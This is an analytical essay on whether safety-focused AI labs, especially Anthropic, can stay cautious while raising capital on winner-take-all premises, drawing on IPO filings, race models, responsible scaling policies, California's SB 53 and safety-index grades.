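# Whether safety-focused AI labs can stay cautious while raising capital on winner-take-all premises

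## Why frontier AI needs outside capital, and how a winner-take-all premise makes delay expensive

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and several of them give safety as their reason for existing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best known of these. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 to develop advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a similar aim, and in 2024 one of its co-founders helped start Safe Superintelligence, which also focuses on safety. All three have raised billions of dollars from investors.

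Raising that money conflicts with caution. Investors pay the most for a lab they expect to lead, and even more if they believe whoever leads will stay ahead, but caution sometimes means letting a rival go first. Whether a lab can raise the money and stay cautious depends a good deal on how much it loses by waiting, and a few lines of arithmetic give a rough estimate of that loss.

### What the money pays for

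A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A model that led in spring can be ordinary by winter because newer models are better, so a lab that wants to stay at the frontier must pay for its next model while it is still selling the current one.

Most of a frontier lab's spending goes on compute, which means chip time and the data centres and electricity behind it. To train a model, a lab runs many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, adjusting the model's billions of internal numbers a little at a time until its outputs improve. Researchers need more chips for experiments, many of which fail. Every answer to a customer also takes chip time, so spending grows with the number of users.

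Anthropic's filings before its stock market listing show that it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or about 55 cents of every dollar of its $16.286 billion revenue (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, operating costs of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on compute it had bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under multi-year contracts.

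Some of the larger losses in the headlines are misleading. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, but Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, puts the operating loss at a little over $8 billion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand.

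Anthropic is selling more shares because of its spending commitments, which Nolan puts at about $895.4 billion, or some thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Most of that is for compute and infrastructure. Data centres take years to build, and a lab has to reserve them before it knows how many customers it will have. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, notes that some of the contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut their own usage fairly quickly. Anthropic has already underestimated its needs once, but if it overestimates them, it pays for idle machines. It needs outside capital to cover its commitments until its income is certain, which may never happen.

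In exchange, investors receive shares, which carry no promise of repayment. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's shareholders should expect no dividends. Their return therefore depends on what later buyers will pay, which depends on the profits those buyers expect. Some investors also gain a customer. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud services, according to the Californian television station KEYT.

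The price of those shares has risen very fast. In the table below, the February 2026 valuation comes from KEYT and the May round from MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. The amount raised in the listing and the valuation at listing both come from The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

| Date | Event | Money raised | Valuation |
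|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Valuation sought from investors | – | $4.1 billion |
| February 2026 | Series G round | $30 billion | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Series H round | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Stock market listing | $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion placed privately | about $1.5 trillion |

The first row is less firm than the others because it records what Anthropic was asking for, while the rest record completed sales. In the May sale, investors paid $65 billion for about 6.7% of the company, at a valuation of $965 billion.

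For the last row, Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion, but existing holders sold 23.6 million of those, so the company raised about $79.4 billion. The valuation depends on which shares are counted. The $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted, meaning that it includes shares that options and similar rights would create (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026), and it implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives a lower valuation at a higher price, $97 a share, which implies about 13.4 billion shares.

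### The premise, the legal purpose and the two races

The winner-take-all premise is that the company with the best models will pull so far ahead, in both capability and profits, that rivals cannot catch up. Anthropic stated it most plainly in its 2023 pitch to investors, which predicted that the leaders would be too far ahead to catch. People who believe the premise today usually point to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. If that works, a lab with a better model also improves faster, and a small lead grows. In Mowshowitz's reading of the 2026 prospectus, recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve it.

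Opinions differ on whether the winner-take-all premise is true and whether Anthropic's share price depends on it. The technology writer John Gruber argues in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (2026) that the offering only makes sense for someone who expects Anthropic to win outright rather than be one peer among several. This seems too strong. The listing price was steep, at about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue, but revenue had grown more than tenfold in a year, and a buyer who expects a few more years of fast growth can justify that price without believing in a single winner. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called a winner-take-all market unlikely because most big institutions will hold shares in all the leading AI companies. But even if investors fund all of those companies, one could still end up with most of the customers.

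Recent price cuts are better evidence against the winner-take-all premise. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, possibly because competitors were cutting their own prices. A company with an unassailable lead would not need to offer such discounts. But the premise is a forecast about a later stage of the technology, so one quarter's discounts cannot refute it.

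Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, states that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The passage does not specify how much weight each should get. This duty is weaker than MoneyWeek's description of a company that prioritises its purpose. It gives directors legal cover to delay a model for safety's sake, but does not by itself establish when they must.

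A race to the bottom is competition in which each company cuts safety work because the others might. Anthropic uses "race to the top" for its aim of making rivals compete on safety by showing that careful practice can succeed commercially. Labs respond to their rivals in both races, which differ in whether caution loses or wins them business. Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that caution and commercial success can conflict. Its success depends in large part on having the best frontier models, and in a passage Mills quotes, the company says their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures to match.

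### What a three-month delay costs

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real lab. A lab has a 50% chance of leading the market, which would be worth $1,000 billion. Holding back its next model for three months of safety work would cut that chance to 40%. The expected cost of the delay depends on how much second place is worth, and the winner-take-all premise assumes it is worth little or nothing.

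| In billions of dollars | Second place worth 100 | Second place worth 800 |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550 | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 800 = 900 |
| Delay | 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 100 = 460 | 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 800 = 880 |
| Cost of the delay | 90 | 20 |

In both columns, the same safety work lowers the chance of finishing first by ten percentage points. The expected cost is that loss multiplied by the gap in value between first and second place, so it is $90 billion in the column with a $900 billion gap and $20 billion in the column with a $200 billion gap.

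Now suppose the delay would remove a risk q that the lab loses everything, for instance through an accident that destroys the company. In the first column, going ahead at once is then worth (1 − q) × 550 and waiting is worth 460, so waiting is better if q exceeds 90/550, or about 16.4%. In the second column, the threshold is 20/900, or about 2.2%. A lab that believes the premise would therefore rationally accept a 10% risk of ruin to avoid three months' delay, while a lab that expects a comfortable second place would wait even if the risk were only 2.5%.

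The example's biggest omission is harm to outsiders. If the same accident would also do $10,000 billion of damage to other people, and the lab counted that damage as its own, the threshold in the first column would fall from 16.4% to 90/10,550, or about 0.9%. Legal liability would make a lab count some of that damage, but a bankrupt company cannot pay for a catastrophe. The example also omits reputation, which could favor either delay or release, because customers may trust a careful supplier more or may leave for a newer model and not come back. Finally, it unrealistically has three months of work reducing the risk to zero.

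When the lab waits, most of the $90 billion it gives up passes to whichever rival takes the lead. If there are two labs and both wait, each is back to a 50% chance, and neither loses anything by the delay in this arithmetic. If only one waits, the other's chance rises to 60%. Going ahead is then worth (1 − q) × $640 billion to that second lab, compared with $550 billion if it had waited too. For any q below about 14%, each lab does better by going ahead whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if both had waited.

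This is a prisoner's dilemma, and people inside the labs describe their position that way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a 2026 petition for an international framework to slow development, arguing that competitive pressure prevents any one lab from slowing down alone.

### A model of the race

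In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out what happens when each team in such a race adjusts to the others. They wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, years before the labs raised any of this money.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

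Enmity, e, was meant to represent hostility between teams or nations, but it can also represent commercial stakes. In the example above, e is 0.9 when second place is worth a tenth of first place, and 0.2 when it is worth eight tenths.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team gains by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. They do this under three assumptions about what teams know.

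If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

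If each team knows only its own capability, teams take fewer precautions the further behind they believe they are. A team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a ceiling of 1.

If every team has full information, only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its probability of success. Staying behind gives it an expected payoff of s × (1 − e), where e is the share of the payoff it loses if the leader succeeds instead. The leader therefore lowers its safety to Δ/e, the point at which overtaking stops being worthwhile. With a lead of 0.3, the leader keeps only a third of full safety when e is 0.9, but can keep full safety when e is 0.2.

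Putting the two values of e into the formulas, with μ set at 2, gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | e = 0.9, two teams | e = 0.9, five teams | e = 0.2, two teams | e = 0.2, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 56% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability | 30% | 64% | 12% | 10% |
| Everyone's capability | 38% | 64% | 10% | 22% |

Enmity (e) affects the risk most here. The risk is lower at e = 0.2 than at e = 0.9 in every case except that of two ignorant teams, where it is zero at both. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but in the middle row at low enmity, it falls slightly from two teams to five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

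Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest. They observed in 2013 that AI researchers were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Labs now publish test scores with each release and watch each other's closely, which puts them much closer to full information, the bottom row. Full information can still be safer than private information when the stakes are small, as the figures for two teams at low enmity show.

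The percentages cannot serve as forecasts, because nobody knows μ or e for the real industry. Armstrong and colleagues claim only that their simple model gives useful insights. They list refinements they left out, including uncertainty about capabilities, different levels of enmity between different teams, and a race that unfolds over time instead of jumping straight to its equilibrium.

The race model's other gaps matter more for companies that raise money. Capability is random in the model, so teams cannot buy more of it and investors have no role. There is a single race with one finish, whereas real labs release new AI models every few months and can recover from a bad one. No government sets a minimum safety level. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, which rules out a race to the top because no customer can prefer the safer product. Anthropic's strategy depends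 on that assumption being wrong at least some of the time.

The worked example and the race model both show, by different routes, that the less second place is worth, the more a lab gives up by being careful. The direction of this effect is therefore more robust than its size. A company that raises money on the winner-take-all premise has told its investors that second place is worth little, and its directors and staff have heard this too. Outsiders cannot observe q, so they can rarely tell whether a given decision to wait or to press on was right. They can check whether the company accepted the loss when caution meant losing money or position, and whether anything besides its own goodwill required it to.

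## The race to the top, Anthropic's argument for competing at the frontier

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a team that takes precautions makes its own AI safer but always slows down. Anthropic justifies its existence by claiming that a careful company can also make its rivals more careful, as long as it competes close enough to the frontier for them to notice.

The company explained why it wanted to work at the frontier in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave the argument its current form in November 2026. Neither essay numbers its premises, but together they come to roughly this:

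1. Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic takes part.
2. Researchers need frontier models for much of the work that would make such AI safe.
3. Frontier models cost so much that a lab needs customers and investors to build them.
4. A careful company that succeeds commercially changes its rivals. They compete with it for recruits and customers, they can copy its published methods, and lawmakers can turn its practices into rules for everyone.
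5. The total risk from AI is therefore lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

### What the argument needs

Amodei treats the first premise as largely settled. He calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because the benefits are large and authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He argues that since many developers can build powerful AI, the size of the risk depends on how they build it.

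The 2023 essay gives four reasons for the claim about research. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique of training a model against a set of written principles. Researchers also need to see how safety properties change as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. All four are reasons to have access to frontier models, but an outside group could in principle have that access without selling models. Anthropic adds that somebody must also build the research into real systems quickly, which is harder to do from outside.

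Only the third premise is about money. In 2023, long before it took on its $895 billion of spending commitments, Anthropic could still say that training a leading system cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope.

None of this requires Anthropic to be first. Safety research needs a model near the frontier, and a company in second or third place can still earn revenue. Leading matters only for influencing rivals, and Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent even from behind, though a leader can "pull others upward with more force". A lab that raises money on the winner-take-all premise has therefore promised its investors more than its safety argument requires. If the premise is true, though, the safety argument is hard to separate from the promise to win, because investors would stop funding a lab in second place and it could no longer build the frontier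 models its safety research needs.

Amodei explains this influence mostly through hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few do, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen customers and the media produce a similar effect.

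The mechanism is plausible because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers, but Amodei doesn't say which practices spread this way, and he is not a neutral source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries about false signals. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X even if it didn't matter to them, and the rival is then misled about what recruits want.

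Even if the first four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because competition from one more strong lab may speed everyone up. Suppose that practices copied from Anthropic remove a fifth of the risk of catastrophe, and that the faster pace raises the risk by a quarter. The two effects cancel, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If the copied practices remove only a twentieth of the risk, a rise of about 5% cancels the benefit. Nobody has measured either effect, so these numbers are only illustrative. The argument depends on how much rivals copy, how good the copied practices are, and how much faster the field moves.

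### How safety frameworks spread

The best evidence that rivals follow Anthropic comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic published it in September 2023, no other company had anything like it. In a review of the policy's record, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. By December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies. The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

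Anthropic deserves some of the credit for this, but how much is unclear. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. He later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more have since joined. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the twelve frameworks in 2025. By then they had made a public promise and expected legislation, so they had reasons to publish that had little to do with Anthropic's example.

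Anthropic's influence is easier to believe in the cases of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which introduced their frameworks before the summit's promises came due, although METR was promoting the same idea. Still, a working policy at a competitor is more persuasive than a proposal from a non-profit, because it shows that a company can adopt such a policy and stay in business. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP.

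The frameworks are broadly similar. METR found that all twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to run a trained model. Nine define capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. The most common concerns are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. A few companies took a different approach. Cohere's framework, for instance, deals largely with ordinary harms such as malware and illegal discrimination.

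The companies' commitments are much less alike in strength. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They also calculated that a company adopting the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%.

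That last figure is awkward for the race-to-the-top argument. If companies reliably copied each other's best practices, their scores, including Anthropic's, would cluster near 54%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, commits to annual external audits of compliance and has a dedicated risk committee. OpenAI has a standing safety advisory group. Anthropic's framework had no equivalent of the committee or the advisory group when Stelling and colleagues scored it. They caution that published commitments may differ from what companies do in practice, and that companies with weaker models can promise more because they are less likely to have to keep those promises. Still, this evidence suggests that companies copied the idea of publishing a safety framework more readily than they copied the most demanding commitments.

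Companies can also copy each other in weakening their safety commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework from 2025 and found that the company had replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise of external testing. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to justify a release by how little risk it added relative to competitors. Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks also had clauses that depended on what other companies were doing. When companies measure themselves against each other, one that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the rest.

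In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it could not have the required safeguards ready in time. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new public reporting that Anthropic adopted in exchange. Karnofsky hopes other companies will make the same change. He argues that none of them would have paused alone for long, so they lose little by admitting it. The new policy also makes the race to the top a rule for Anthropic itself, by committing it to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards where they work better and cost about the same.

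There is some evidence that technical methods spread as well. To meet its RSP, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical and biological weapons. It reports that some other companies have since introduced similar ones. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to such misuse without something like the RSP. If he is right, the policy reduced risk at Anthropic even before anyone copied it.

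### What the laws took over

California's SB 53, which the legislature passed in September 2025, turned the voluntary framework into a legal duty. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* puts that at about five to eight companies. Each must publish a framework and comply with it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer:

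- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and applies safeguards when a model reaches them;
- uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- manages risks from models it uses internally.

This is deliberately close to METR's list of common elements. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, states that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" to create a level playing field.

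However, the law sets no particular standard for a developer's framework, so a developer can comply by following a weak one. A developer may also weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. To meet objections, legislators dropped independent audits that would have been required from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

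According to Anthropic, New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund list it with SB 53 and the EU AI Act as laws that built on the voluntary frameworks. In the EU, companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. METR quotes the code's requirement that signatories define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not yet reached. The RSP similarly sets out safeguards for capabilities that don't exist yet. European companies submit their plans privately to a government agency, while SB 53 requires publication.

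Karnofsky thinks lawmakers currently find it much easier to require what companies already do than anything new. He counts "have an RSP-ish policy" as a large part of the most promising regulation, but says no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause. This gives early movers like Anthropic real influence over the form of the rules, but it also means that companies' voluntary practices can limit what the law requires. Under SB 53, for example, developers must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", which may be weak if companies agree on little.

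Anthropic endorsed the bill, praising its disclosure requirements over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, a broader California bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed even the narrower bill. The legislative record is consistent with two interpretations. Supporters of Anthropic can reasonably say that a frontier company's backing helped a modest law pass over industry opposition. A critic could answer that the voluntary frameworks gave legislators a mild alternative to the law they had first wanted.

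### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices twice a year. For the newest edition, from July 2026, the institute used public documents and a survey of the companies to collect evidence up to 3 June on nine companies across 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averaged their grades.

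| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F |
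| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | F | F |

The number in brackets is an average on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F is 0. Existential safety covers how prepared a company is for AI so capable that humans could lose control of it.

Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment because it tests for more dangers and works with more outside testers. Anthropic is therefore more careful than its rivals by this measure, but the race-to-the-top argument also holds that Anthropic has made those rivals more careful than they would otherwise have been. The grades can't establish this, because there is no industry without Anthropic to compare them with. Changes over time are a little more informative. Between the Index's two editions, one company improved and four got worse, which counts against the argument, though six months is a short time and reviewers'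 expectations may have risen. Even if a company does improve, the cause could be Anthropic, a new law or the Index itself, which the institute publishes to shame companies into improving.

The low grades also suggest that the mechanism doesn't reach every lab. The Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, all Chinese, have published no safety framework. Amodei's account of recruiting depends on labs competing for the same people, and a researcher who picks Anthropic over OpenAI puts little pressure on these companies.

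The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. The institute's first recommendation to Anthropic is to restore its pause commitment.

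### Objections and replies

Amodei concedes the most obvious objection, that being ahead "also accelerates the field". When one lab releases a better model, the others have to match it, and investors give them the money to try. Mowshowitz says, in summary, that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. Anthropic had already written in a 2023 essay that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technologies.

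*What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier but, according to the post, did not clearly acknowledge a change of policy.

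Anthropic's defenders reply that the field would move fast anyway. Karnofsky says some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause by one lab as an opportunity. He is probably right, and Anthropic's rivals would carry on if it stopped today. But they may be moving faster now because Anthropic has pushed them for several years, and his argument doesn't address that. The reply is also a better defense of a company that keeps up with the others than of one that leads them, since the leader sets the pace.

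Mowshowitz uses Amodei's footnote against him, arguing that if the race to the top works from second place, or from a tie for first, Anthropic could keep much of its influence while speeding up the field less. Amodei answers that the effect is weaker when a company is behind. The history of the RSP, Anthropic's clearest success in influencing rivals, gives Mowshowitz some support. Anthropic published it in September 2023, before it led the field, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely regarded as the strongest model available. To influence rivals then, Anthropic needed to be a credible competitor, which took capital but not first place. One success is weak evidence, though, and a more expensive practice might spread only if the market leader adopts it.

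Rivals may also copy a standard that is too low to help. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, and the reviewers' D+ for existential safety is consistent with his view. A copy can be worse than the original. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) criticises OpenAI's framework for letting the company's chief executive override safety recommendations. Readers who see twelve published frameworks may feel safer than the contents warrant.

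The value of partial safety measures depends on how much they reduce risk. Karnofsky expects each improvement to reduce it a little, and he rejects the view that disaster is almost certain unless safety measures become dramatically better. Amodei believes that good choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz describes Amodei's position as a belief in operational excellence plus a moderate amount of caution. If Karnofsky and Amodei are right, even a mediocre standard does some good when everyone adopts it. But if controlling very capable AI requires something far beyond current methods, such a standard does almost no good however widely it is adopted, and the added speed does only harm. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic considered both possibilities plausible and did not choose between them.

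The objection most relevant to fundraising is that the argument can excuse any single compromise. If the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, then almost anything that keeps it there looks justified, whether a new investor, a faster release or a looser policy. People who reason this way compare a slightly compromised Anthropic with no Anthropic at all, but the fairer comparison is usually with a somewhat smaller Anthropic that refused the compromise. Anthropic followed this pattern when it justified dropping its pause commitment. Williams and Freund report the company's claim that if it slowed down while others did not, it would lose its ability to do safety research. They accept that reasoning and think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep.

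In notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the independent researcher Andy Matuschak found no discussion of the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, all of whom would face enormous pressure to accelerate. He also found no explanation of why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's account of recruiting addresses the point about other labs. On incentives, he points to the company's record, saying it has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz considers that record mixed, writing that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes acts because circumstances leave it no choice.

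Anthropic says when the argument would stop applying. Amodei writes that the company would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely, and the 2023 essay says that in the most pessimistic scenarios Anthropic's job would be to sound the alarm. But the same essay warns that the signs of such a scenario may be sudden and hard to spot. Karnofsky expects a long period in which Anthropic can't show that the risk is low and can't convince anyone else that it is high. During that period, the argument for staying at the frontier would still apply, and Anthropic would still need to raise more capital.

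## The 2023 pitch to investors that the leaders would be too far ahead to catch

In the spring of 2023, Anthropic's pitch deck for its Series C funding round predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". This was more pessimistic about trailing companies than Amodei's account of the race to the top, in which Anthropic keeps some influence over its rivals even when it isn't leading. A year later, a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* quoted the prediction as evidence that Anthropic was racing, and a long argument followed about what the company had promised.

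### What the deck told investors

TechCrunch obtained Anthropic's fundraising documents and reported on them in April 2023. A day later, VentureBeat's *As Anthropic seeks billions to take on OpenAI, 'industrial capture' is nigh* reported that Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years, take on OpenAI and enter more than a dozen industries. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic planned to sell companies in those industries access to its models through an API, which lets a customer's own software call the model.

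Anthropic was asking for more than the whole company was worth, to challenge a rival worth about six times as much. Fast Company Middle East gives a valuation of $4.6 billion for Anthropic in March 2023 and about $27 billion for OpenAI in late April. The earlier investments in Anthropic that VentureBeat lists come to about $1 billion. More than half of that came from a single round funded mostly by Sam Bankman-Fried and others at FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, which had since gone bankrupt. The forecast gave investors a reason to invest immediately, because if it was right, money that arrived in 2027 would come too late.

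The journalist Eric Newcomer (2023) got his own copy of the deck and described more of it in *Thinking Through the AI Hype*. Anthropic expected that within three years it could serve as a "1-1 tutor, coach, or therapist for anyone in the world", and that AI would write film scripts, songs and video games. Newcomer found the deck's examples believable.

Like Anthropic, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace thought timing would decide the market. In an internal email quoted by VentureBeat, he wrote that the first company with a product wins in the long run in such shifts, and that the difference is "sometimes" a matter of weeks. Start-ups were also struggling to rent enough specialised computers, which favoured companies already backed by a large cloud provider. But the VentureBeat article also describes a surge of open-source models, which anyone could download and build on, so it was also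 possible to predict that others would catch up with the leaders.

The deck's version of the winner-take-all premise is tied to a date, which makes it especially hard for a company to be cautious. If the premise is right, a three-month delay that would be a nuisance in 2023 could leave a company permanently behind in 2025. Safety work is most likely to require a delay when models become much more capable, which is also when, according to the deck, no company could risk one. Shareholders who invested on that basis would have good reason to object to a delay.

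Anthropic warned investors that it might disappoint them. In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that every traditional investor looked at the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would eventually choose most of the board. Some didn't mind it, and others were alarmed that "this body of random people" could act against shareholder value. Amodei said these conversations led to a discussion of what Anthropic might do that investors wouldn't like. Investors heard about the company's mission as well as its forecast, but a general warning is easier to accept than a pause in the one year that is supposed to matter.

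### What Anthropic had said about the frontier

Before the deck, Anthropic was cautious in its public statements but never promised to stay behind. In *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast recorded when the company was about a year old, Dario Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build models far bigger than other organisations were building. He also didn't want to add to the hype about large models. In the same answer, he said Anthropic should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art".

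In its March 2023 essay on AI safety, published a month before the TechCrunch story, Anthropic said it generally kept its capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had kept the first Claude model for research in 2022, and was deploying it now that the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. A reader pointed out in the essay's comments that this wording implied Claude was still somewhat ahead of what the public could use. This puzzled the reader, because an Anthropic employee had recently described a strategy of staying near the front without being at the very front.

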